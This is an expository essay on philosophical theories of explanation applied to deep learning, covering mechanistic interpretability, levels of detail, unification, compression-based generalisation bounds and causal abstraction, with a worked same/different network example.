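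Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) applies the mechanists' method to deep neural networks. Researchers break the system into parts or operations (decomposition), match the operations to the parts that perform them (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (recomposition). Rabiza's main example is a 2021 OpenAI study of the units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers sorted the units in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced how edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme, and its curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

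Single units are often the wrong parts to look for, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes work from 2023 in which researchers at Anthropic split the activity of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features". Each feature is a pattern of activity across many units and responds to something like legal language or DNA sequences. A human judge who did not know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the units. The researchers could also choose how many features to extract, from a small number that gave a coarse, clear picture of the network to a larger number that gave a finer one.

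Rabiza concedes that a strict mechanist would call this a sketch, because it leaves out the chips that run the network. He replies that the hardware rarely affects whether a network's decisions are right, except where speed is critical, as in a self-driving car. Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular machinery because nobody knew what it was. Researchers with access to a network can read every weight, so they have to decide what to leave out.

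### The case for going all the way down

Sober defends lower-level explanations with three arguments. First, adding lower-level detail never spoils an explanation; at worst, the explanation "explains too much". Second, the lower-level processes are what actually produce the effect. Third, physics is causally complete in a way that other sciences are not, because every physical event has a full set of physical causes, while economists must often cite causes outside economics, such as earthquakes.

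Sober's own example of smoking and lung cancer shows a drawback of this view. He suggests that the carcinogens in smoke explain the disease more deeply than smoking does. But smoking makes a difference to most of the cases, and each carcinogen to only some. Someone who wants to know why lung cancer is common among smokers would learn less from an account of any single chemical.

A full list of carcinogens would avoid this difficulty. Franklin-Hall and Weslake have this kind of complete explanation in mind when they object that interventionism always favours the most detailed description. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of why a car accelerates. The first includes only the fact that the driver pressed the pedal, and the second also describes the engine. With the second, we can answer every question we could answer with the first, and also say what would happen if a part of the engine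 failed.

Weslake makes the argument with an example from Woodward. A gas fills a cylinder closed by a piston. Someone pulls the piston back, and the gas expands while a heater keeps its temperature at *T*. We could explain the new pressure by following each of roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules through its collisions and adding up their impacts on the walls. Or we could use the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas and *R* a constant. Woodward claimed that the molecular explanation fails to show when the pressure would have been different. Weslake answers that physicists can recover the gas law's predictions by applying the laws of molecular motion to many possible starting arrangements. Those laws therefore give every answer that the gas law gives, and many more.

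Weslake proposes that an explanation can also be deep by being abstract, meaning that it applies to many possible systems, so he does not conclude that physics always explains best. The gas law, for example, applies to countless arrangements of molecules and would hold whether they obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics, while an explanation that lists every molecule's position applies to only one arrangement. Hitchcock and Woodward would call this wider application scope rather than depth.

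Woodward gives two replies. One is that an explanation has to show its answers explicitly, not merely imply them. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, even though he had helped create the theory that describes electrons, from which superconductivity presumably follows in principle. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on.

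His other answer is that fine detail can stop mattering once we know the values of coarser variables. He calls this conditional irrelevance. Fine-grained variables *Y* are irrelevant to an explanandum *E*, conditional on coarse variables *X*, when

- interventions on *X* change *E*,
- interventions on *Y* also change *E* if nothing is held fixed, and
- interventions on *Y* that leave the values of *X* unchanged do not change *E*.

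The gas comes very close to meeting these conditions. Speeding up all the molecules raises the pressure, so their speeds matter, but it also raises the temperature. One mole of gas at 300 kelvins in a 25-litre container has a pressure of about 100 kilopascals, and we can rearrange the molecules or trade speeds among them without changing that, provided the temperature and volume stay the same. There are exceptions, such as all the molecules moving in the same direction, but their total probability is zero. We therefore lose almost nothing by citing only temperature and volume to explain the pressure, though we would need the molecular details to explain why a particular molecule hit the wall at a particular spot.

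Whether a system has coarse variables like temperature is a matter of fact, and Woodward finds it striking that so many systems have them. Computer scientists have since developed related ideas into formal conditions for when one causal model correctly summarises another.

Conditional irrelevance permits coarse explanations without requiring them. Woodward shows that people with limited time and computing power can often use a coarse explanation without missing anything relevant to the question they asked. But he also says that a complete list of colours, marked to show which ones make Sophie peck, represents the dependence just as well as "red" does, if less concisely. He therefore does not show that a coarse explanation would be better for someone with unlimited time and computing power, which is what Weslake wanted to establish.

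### Bob's cough

Darren Bradley argues in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* that more information always makes an explanation better. In his view, the examples seem to favor omitting detail only because philosophers conflate two parts of an explanation: the base, which states the particular facts, and the link, a conditional that connects those facts to what is being explained.

Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a stronger claim than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Removing Bob from the link therefore adds information, but removing him from the base loses it, since "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". According to Bradley, the best explanation is that Bob coughed and that any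 cough annoys the conductor. In Sophie's case, it is that the chip was scarlet, that scarlet is a shade of red, and that she pecks at anything red.

This settles the dispute about links and fits Woodward's preference for claims that represent more of the dependence. Bradley's view of the base is harder to accept. He holds that we explain Socrates's death better by saying that he drank hemlock than by saying that he drank poison, and better still by describing how a chemical in hemlock blocks the receptors that make muscles contract. He also accepts that adding that Socrates held the cup in his left hand improves the explanation. He says this detail seems not to help only because we have limited time and interest, and that someone with odd enough background beliefs might need to know which hand it was.

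By the same reasoning, mentioning John Jones's birth control pills would improve the explanation of why he did not become pregnant. Bradley can answer that the pills belong only in the base, and that including a fact there does not imply that anything depends on it. But then we need the link to work out which facts in the base matter, and a base that contained every truth would not help us find them.

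### Weights, activations or an algorithm

The same choice arises for a neural network. One might read two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and answer whether they add up to at least 10. It would answer yes for 7 and 5.

We could explain the answer by listing every weight and every multiplication. Sober's arguments all favour this list, because it is complete, it describes the operations that produce the output, and we can use it to calculate the effect of changing any weight. Strevens's procedure would shorten the list by replacing exact weights with ranges within which the answer stays yes. That might still leave thousands of ranges, without showing that the network is adding.

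Alternatively, we could look for a group of activations that represents the sum. Suppose we find a candidate halfway through the network. To test it, we run the network on 7 and 5 but overwrite those activations with the ones from a run on 8 and 4. The sum is still 12, so the answer should still be yes. If we use the activations from 2 and 3 instead, the answer should change to no. If every such swap gives the expected answer, then the answer depends on the sum these activations represent and not on any other differences between them.

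We could also give only the algorithm, which is to add the numbers and compare the result with 10. This may be all that a user of the network wants. It would be equally true of a network with quite different weights, or of a pocket calculator, so it is general in the way the Lotka-Volterra equations are. Weslake would count that generality as a kind of depth. Craver would presumably call the algorithm a sketch until somebody found the parts of the network that carry out each step.

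How much detail an explanation should keep depends partly on what is being explained. The sum of a network's two inputs may be enough to explain why it answered yes, but not why it gave that answer a probability of 0.93 rather than 0.97, which could depend on small differences among the weights. The right amount of detail also depends on how the network behaves. Suppose it answers yes to 7 and 3 but no to 6 and 4. Both pairs add up to 10, so the sum alone does not determine the answer, and an explanation that cites only the sum leaves out something that makes a difference.

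## Explanations from unification, compression and mathematics

Nearly all the good explanations discussed so far cite causes. Strevens holds that every answer to a why-question cites causes, at least in an extended sense of "cause". Interventionists can disagree, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy their theory describes causal explanation without ruling out other kinds. The dispute matters for learning systems because people often explain the success of large networks by saying that the networks find simple solutions, and simplicity does not seem to be a cause.

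### Many facts from few patterns

Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by unifying. Newton's laws cover cannonballs, planets and tides, and in each case a physicist works out the forces on a body, applies *F* = *ma* and derives how it moves. Kitcher called a reusable template like this an argument pattern. The best set of patterns balances having few patterns against deriving many facts, and a derivation explains its conclusion if its pattern belongs to that set. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, describes the guiding idea as compression, because a unified science leaves fewer facts that we have to accept without explanation.

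This definition doesn't mention causes, so Kitcher had to say why a flagpole's height explains its shadow and not the reverse. He answered that we already derive the sizes of things from how people made them or how they grew. That pattern gives us the height of the pole and of objects that cast no shadow. A separate pattern for deriving heights from shadows would lengthen our list of patterns without letting us derive any new facts.

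This works for the flagpole, but Eric Barnes pointed out a case where it fails. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' positions next year from their positions now, or the reverse. Both derivations use the same equations and yield equally many facts, so neither is more unifying, yet next year's positions do not explain this year's. Pushing Mars today would change its position next year but not its position last year. The direction of the explanation comes from this difference and not from unification.

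In 2022 Prasetya argued that neural networks are not explainable on Kitcher's account, because a derivation through millions of weights applies to essentially one network. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a derivation can explain without being as unifying as possible. Freeborn thinks the answer varies between networks. Training can fit one region of inputs at a time, and once a network gets every training example right, there is little pressure on it to replace these separate fits with a general rule. Some networks do replace them, including one that memorises sums and later learns an algorithm for them. Even then, a formula that unifies a network's outputs may describe the wrong computation, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. Researchers can distinguish these algorithms by intervening inside the network.

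### Strawberries and bridges

A mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. The same explanation would work for marbles, and it would still work if the laws of physics were different. Marc Lange and others conclude that this explanation works by showing that her failure had to happen whatever the causes were.

Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, reply that the failure depends on the number of strawberries, since she would have succeeded with 21 or 24. They test whether this dependence matters by varying how much of it we know. Suppose we know only that nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three children. It isn't clear that we can explain anything with this. If we also learn that 24 would have worked, we have a thin explanation, and if we learn the rule about multiples of three,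 we have a good one. What we know is equally independent of physics at every stage, so this independence can't be what improves the explanation. The argument relies on intuitions about what explains what, but the test is fair because it changes one thing at a time.

The city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting two river banks and two islands, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained why in the 1730s. A walker who arrives on a piece of land by one bridge and leaves by another uses up two of its bridges. A piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so the walk is possible only if at most two pieces have an odd number. In Königsberg all four did, since one had five bridges and the others had three each. Adding or removing any one bridge would have left only two pieces with an odd number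 and made the walk possible.

Strevens counts this as an ordinary causal explanation. A walk is a causal process, and Euler's mathematics helps us see that the layout makes a difference to the failure, while the walker's speed and choice of route don't. Woodward allows for non-causal explanations, which answer what-if questions about changes that we can't regard as interventions. One of his examples is that planets have stable orbits because space has three dimensions. In four dimensions, gravity would weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and a slightly disturbed planet would spiral inwards or fly away. We can calculate this even though we can't say what it would be to intervene on the number of dimensions.

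The bridges fit either view, because people can build and demolish them. Woodward's view fits the planets better, since no process leads from the number of dimensions to a stable orbit. Explanations like Euler's may also be useful in machine learning. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) proposes them for networks too complex to explain only by taking them apart.

### Water, carbon dioxide and magnets

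Some patterns hold across systems that have little in common physically. When we heat water under enough pressure, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 374 °C the difference between them disappears. For carbon dioxide this happens at 31 °C. Just below this critical temperature, *T*₀, the difference in density follows the same rule in both:

density difference ≈ *A*(*T*₀ − *T*)ᵝ, with β ≈ 0.33

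*T*₀ and *A* vary from one substance to another, but β does not. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the difference by about a fifth in either substance. Magnets whose atoms can point only up or down lose their magnetisation with the same β, an agreement physicists call universality.

They explain it by renormalisation, which means replacing small blocks of molecules or atoms with averages, rescaling the result and repeating. Each repetition reduces the effect of most details of the forces. If the forces have a short range, β depends only on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that changes, such as whether the atoms can point only along one axis or in any direction.

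Robert Batterman takes this to be a non-causal explanation, because it works by showing that the molecular details don't matter. But it also shows that β depends on the system's dimension and symmetry. In an effectively two-dimensional magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, β is 1/8, and in a three-dimensional magnet whose atoms can point in any direction, it is about 0.37. Woodward can therefore treat the molecular details as conditionally irrelevant to β, given the dimension and symmetry, although they still matter to *T*₀. Strevens's procedure would delete the same details from the explanation for each substance, but he would have trouble combining the results, since water and a magnet are hardly neighbours in the sense required for cohesion.

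### Why large networks generalise

A similar question arises about large neural networks, because networks of many designs do well on new cases when classical learning theory gives no reason to expect it. Test error is the probability of a mistake on a new case from the same source as the training data. According to the classical theory, training error is a good guide to test error if the set of rules that training could produce is not too flexible, where a rule gives an answer for every possible input.

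*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard set of photographs with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, which means the set of rules available to them was extremely flexible. With the true labels, the same networks also did well on new photographs.

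Many researchers answer that training tends to find simple rules among the vast number that fit. An old theorem makes part of this answer precise. We give every rule in a countable list a name made of bits, using a code in which no name is the beginning of another, and we must choose the code before seeing the data. Let *K* be the length of a rule's name and *n* the number of independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

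test error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. The probability that its training error is below its true error by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²). But training picks a rule because it did well on the data, so we need a guarantee that covers every rule at once. We divide a total risk of δ among all the rules, giving a rule whose name has length *K* the share δ × 2⁻ᴷ. The shares add up to no more than δ because no rule's name is the beginning of another's. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to a rule's share and solving for *t* gives the square root in the bound.

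Suppose a rule takes 10,000 bits to describe, the training set has a million examples and δ is 0.05. Then *K* ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln 20 is about 3. Dividing their sum by two million gives 0.00347, whose square root is about 0.059. If the rule makes mistakes on 2% of the training examples, its test error is at most 7.9%, however many weights it has, unless we drew one of the unlucky 5% of training sets.

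In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that bounds like this one remove much of the mystery. Researchers use the size of the network's compressed file as an upper limit on *K*. For a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they have guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% with 95% probability. The bound also handles random labels correctly. Memorising a million random yes-or-no labels takes about a million bits, which raises the square root to 0.59, so the bound guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin, and no rule could do better on such labels.

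### A guarantee or an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim might have liked this derivation, because it shows that low test error was to be expected. It does less well by Woodward's standard, because we can use the bound to work out how the guarantee would change with more data or a longer rule, but not how the actual error would change, which can be far below the guaranteed limit.

The limit can change while the error stays the same. If we had chosen a code in which the same rule took a million bits instead of 10,000, the limit would have been 0.53 higher, but the network would have made exactly the same mistakes.

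Wilson answers that the choice of programming language matters little, because a program that translates one language into another usually takes up kilobytes at most. This is reasonable for large networks and large data sets. In the example above, one extra kilobyte would raise the square root from 0.059 to 0.079. But the theorem does not require the code to favour rules that anyone would call simple. The guarantee comes from committing to a short list in advance, so it would be just as good if we gave short names to very complicated rules before seeing the data and one of them fitted.

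Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that appeals to simplicity do not fully explain good generalisation. The classical theorems connect it to the flexibility of a whole set of rules, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual rules. Compression bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem and does not follow from the theorem. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor can be seen as favouring rules that are simple by some measure, so finding such a preference in a network is only a starting point for an explanation.

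The bound explains why a short rule's good training score was probably not luck, but not why a short rule fits the data or why training finds it.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure description length without choosing a code for the weights. They train a network on growing portions of the data and add up how badly each version predicts the next block of labels, then subtract the corresponding total for the final network. The result correlates with generalisation error at above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The measure is useful because it needs no separate test set. But each new block acts as a small test of the network trained so far, so we should expect the measure to track generalisation whether or not compression explains it.

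### Weakening the preference for simple rules

An experiment that changes a network's preference for simplicity while keeping the task fixed can show more than a correlation. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that networks with random weights mostly compute simple rules, but researchers could not easily weaken this preference to test its effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025) by using a particular type of unit and increasing the spread of the random starting weights.

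Mingard and colleagues' main test used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. This gives 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They measured a rule's complexity by how far they could compress its list of 128 outputs. They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity did significantly worse. A learner that picked randomly from the 2⁶⁴ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance.

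The number of rules grows roughly as 2ᴷ with their complexity *K*, so complicated rules far outnumber simple ones. In networks with a small spread, the probability of any particular rule fell with *K* at about the same rate, which cancelled the growth. With a large spread, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but this did not make up for the greater number of complicated ones.

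A larger spread also makes the networks more sensitive to small changes in their inputs, which might explain the effect instead. Mingard and colleagues have some evidence against this alternative. They combined the probabilities from untrained networks with the training data to predict how complex the trained networks' rules would be, and the predictions were close. A larger spread also made generalisation worse on photographs and handwritten digits, but those systems were too big for the full calculation. Wilson cites further evidence against explaining generalisation by the details of training. When researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, the network generalised competitively with ordinarily trained ones.

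### Why simple rules suit the data

All of Mingard and colleagues' networks did badly on complicated targets. A preference for simple rules therefore explains success only on tasks that simple rules fit, and it does not explain why so many real tasks are like that. Saying that the world is simple does little more than restate the question. Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider whether people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

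Batterman and Woodward made a more specific proposal in 2025. They suggested that photographs of the real world have distinctive statistics, including power-law relationships, which deep networks are well suited to finding and using. We could test this by altering those statistics in a set of images and seeing whether the networks still generalise. The proposal explains less than a universal preference for simplicity would. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others in which a common type of network was nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

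The rule that compresses the data best also depends on how much data there is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, which includes both the rule and corrections for its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network can use a shortcut that takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, or a reliable feature that takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 1,900 examples, after which the reliable feature does. If networks learn this way, collecting more examples from the same source can change which feature they use.

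## When a simple causal model is a correct summary of a complex one

A short summary can fit the observed data well and still give wrong answers about interventions. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. Researchers tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. Some trials found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) attributes the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus the paper cites, LDL promotes heart disease while HDL protects against it. Suppose a patient has 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. One diet brings the total to 200 by adding 30 units of LDL, and another by adding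 30 of HDL. We can't say what a total of 200 would do to the patient's heart without knowing which diet produced it.

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition that rules out summaries like this one. The condition became a foundation of the theory of causal abstraction, which later authors tightened and then applied to neural networks.

### Intervening first or summarising first

Let *L* be a detailed, low-level causal model and *H* a simpler, high-level one. We need two functions to compare them. The abstraction map, τ, turns each state of *L* into a state of *H*, where a state gives a value to every variable. In the cholesterol example, τ adds LDL to HDL and leaves heart disease as it is. The other function, ω, matches interventions on *L* with interventions on *H*. If *i* is an intervention, Lᵢ is the low-level model after that intervention, and Run(Lᵢ) is the state that its rules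 then produce. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

A simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one when two procedures give the same result. The first is to intervene on the detailed model, run it and summarise the result. The second is to summarise the intervention and run only the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues stated this condition for probabilities, and the version here is a simpler one for deterministic models.

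Total cholesterol fails the test. Both diets correspond to the same high-level intervention, "set the total to 200", so they give the same right-hand side. The left-hand side differs because one diet harms the heart and the other protects it.

Other sums and averages do give a correct summary. Suppose two causes, *W*₁ and *W*₂, have two effects, *Z*₁ = 2*W*₁ + *W*₂ and *Z*₂ = *W*₁ + 2*W*₂. Each cause adds 3 per unit to the two effects combined, so the average effect is always three times the average cause, however we divide a change between *W*₁ and *W*₂. Rubenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which requires every low-level cause to have the same total effect. They also proved that we can leave out variables that nobody intervenes on, and can sometimes replace a model of a changing process with a model of the state it settles into.

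Rubenstein and colleagues also require the map ω from low-level to high-level interventions to preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, the high-level counterpart of the first must extend that of the second. Otherwise, the high-level model can misrepresent how interventions combine. Suppose *X*₁ is always 1 unless somebody changes it, *X*₂ varies, and the high-level model contains only their sum. Setting *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting *X*₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the low-level model the second step leaves the first in place, but in the high-level model "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1". Someone who used only the high-level model would wrongly conclude that the second step had to undo the first.

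### Which interventions have a counterpart

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that an exact transformation can still relate models that disagree about basic causal facts. Their example can be adapted to two models of a switch and a lamp, one in which the switch controls the lamp and another in which the two have separate causes. In the first model we allow only interventions on the switch, and in the second only interventions that set the switch and lamp to the same value. If ω matches "turn the switch on" with "turn both on", matching interventions always have matching results, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

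This problem arises because ω can be chosen freely, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves the rest open. We apply τ to every low-level state compatible with that intervention. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. In the lamp example τ changes nothing, so "turn the switch on" can only correspond to itself, and the two models no longer match. Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level state to be the summary of some low-level state, so the high-level model can't contain possibilities that the detailed model lacks.

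Many low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern imagine an election with 99 voters. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, recording only how many people in each group vote yes and which side wins. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its count, so that intervention has a counterpart. Forcing one person to vote yes has no counterpart, because it only guarantees that the group's count is at least one. Some high-level interventions are just as problematic. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. A claim that one model summarises another therefore has to specify which interventions it covers.

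The voting model is an example of constructive abstraction, the form of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern expected to be most useful in practice. We sort the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus an optional leftover group that is left out of the summary. For each high-level variable, a separate map computes its value from the values of the variables in its group. Together these maps determine τ and ω, and the result must satisfy the condition for an exact transformation.

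Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any such grouping is a combination of three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. A small neural network illustrates all three.

### A circuit and the network it summarises

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. If each object is a 0 or a 1, a circuit with four inputs can do the task:

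*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0

*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

The network does the same task with weighted sums and the function ReLU(*n*) = max(0, *n*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its first layer of units compares the members of each pair:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄)

*h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

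When the first pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. When it differs, one of them is 1 and the other 0. The second layer compares the pairs with each other:

*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

*k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

*k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂)

*k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)

The output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄)

where 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. The sixteen possible inputs fall into four cases:

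| First pair | Second pair | *h*₁ + *h*₂ | *h*₃ + *h*₄ | *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, *k*₄ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the last case the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

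The network and the circuit agree on every input, but a table of the sixteen answers would also agree with the network. To show that the circuit summarises how the network works, we have to match their parts. Each input *A* corresponds to the input *x* with the same number. *B*₁ corresponds to the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂, and is 1 when they are equal. *B*₂ corresponds in the same way to *h*₃ and *h*₄. *C* corresponds to *y*, and is 1 when *y* is 0. The summary ignores the four *k* units. It merges *h*₁ and *h*₂ into one variable and merges two of that variable's values, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "different".

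### Putting part of one run into another

We can test this matching with interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs, as with the network that added two numbers. We run the network on one input, called the base, and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, called the source. We then make the same swap in the circuit and compare the results.

Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and we replace the base's value of the variable for the first pair with the source's. In the circuit, the base gives *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 1 and *C* = 1, and the source gives *B*₁ = 0. Setting *B*₁ to 0 in the base run leaves *B*₂ at 1, so *C* becomes 0 and the answer changes from yes to no.

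In the network, the base makes all four *h* units 0, and the source makes them 1, 0, 0, 0. We overwrite *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the base run with 1 and 0, leaving the inputs and the other two *h* units alone. The second layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and *y* becomes 0.01, which means no. Summarising the network's whole state now gives inputs of 1, 1, 0, 0 with *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 1 and *C* = 0, which is the same as the circuit's state after its own intervention.

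The source already gives the answer no by itself, so this swap alone is weak evidence. Keeping the source and changing the base to (1, 1, 1, 0) gives a stronger test. The base and the source each get a no on their own, because exactly one pair differs in each. After the swap, the circuit has *B*₁ = 0 and *B*₂ = 0, so it should answer yes. In the network, the *h* units become 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives *y* = 0 and the answer yes. The network, like the circuit, combines a comparison from one input with a comparison from the other.

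We could also set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1, a state that no input produces. The rule for *B*₁ would classify the pair as the same because the two units are equal. But their sum is 2, so if the second pair matches, *y* is 0.02 and the network outputs no, while the circuit would output yes. We therefore have to leave the map for *B*₁ undefined for this state. Beckers and Halpern required maps that cover every state, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow partial ones. Interchange interventions on whole groups avoid the problem because they insert only values that the network produces on some input.

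The circuit is also an exact summary of the network only on the original sixteen inputs, where every number is 0 or 1. On other numbers it is approximate. The two terms with a weight of −0.99 help the network handle pairs that differ by unequal amounts. On (1, 0, 3, 0), for example, it correctly outputs yes. But on (1, 0, 1, 0.999) it gives *y* ≈ 0.008, which means no, although both pairs differ. It makes this mistake whenever the gap in one pair is less than about half a percent of the gap in the other.

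### Re-carving a system before grouping it

Grouping works when each high-level variable depends on a separate set of low-level variables, but many useful quantities share low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with mass *m*, speed *v* and height *h*, which we might summarise by its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and its potential energy, 9.81*mh*. Both energies depend on mass, so we cannot compute them from separate groups of variables.

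Trained neural networks raise a similar difficulty, because they usually spread a piece of information over many units that also carry other information. The solution is to change the variables before grouping them. A translation re-describes a system with new variables, from which we can always recover the old values. Replacing two numbers with their sum and difference is a translation, and so is rotating the axes of a graph. The new variables have their own rules, which follow from the old rules and the translation.

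Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two operations to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm written as a causal model. The system implements the algorithm if we can translate the system's variables, using a translation from some agreed class, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. For a network that had learned the task with two pairs, rotating one layer was enough, although researchers had to search for the right rotation.

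Their second circuit shows what a translation can do. It gives the same answers as the first one, but its rules are

*D*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*D*₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, otherwise 0

*C* = *D*₂

*D*₂ computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and *C* copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and grouping variables can't create one that does. If the inputs and outputs of the two circuits correspond, only *D*₁ and *D*₂ are left to correspond to *B*₁ and *B*₂. But *D*₁ can't correspond to either, because *B*₁ and *B*₂ both affect the answer in the first circuit and *D*₁ affects nothing in the second.

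The missing information is still there, in the relation between *D*₁ and *D*₂. If *D*₁ = 1, the first pair matches, so the final answer is yes exactly when the second pair matches too. If *D*₁ = 0, the answer is yes exactly when the second pair differs. In both cases the second pair matches when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. We can therefore translate with

*B*₁ = *D*₁

*B*₂ = 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂, otherwise 0

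and translate back with *D*₁ = *B*₁ and *D*₂ = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0. In the new variables, *B*₂ depends only on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* is 1 when *B*₁ = *B*₂. These are the rules of the first circuit.

Now suppose we want to set *B*₁ to 0 in the second circuit. An intervention on *B*₁ must leave the rule for *B*₂ alone, so *B*₂ should still record whether *A*₃ = *A*₄. Translating back gives *D*₁ = 0. It also makes *D*₂ equal to 1 when *B*₂ = 0, which is when *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ. We have to change two rules to intervene on one variable. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

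| Intervention | New rule for *D*₁ | New rule for *D*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set *B*₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 if *A*₃ ≠ *A*₄, otherwise 0 |
| Set *B*₁ to 1 | 1 | 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0 |
| Set *B*₂ to 0 | unchanged | 1 if *A*₁ ≠ *A*₂, otherwise 0 |
| Set *B*₂ to 1 | unchanged | 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0 |

We can check the first row on the earlier base input, (1, 1, 0, 0). Setting *B*₁ to 0 makes *D*₁ = 0 and, because *A*₃ = *A*₄, also makes *D*₂ = 0. The answer is then no, as it was in the first circuit and the network. Overwriting only *D*₁ with 0 would have left *D*₂ at 1 and the answer at yes.

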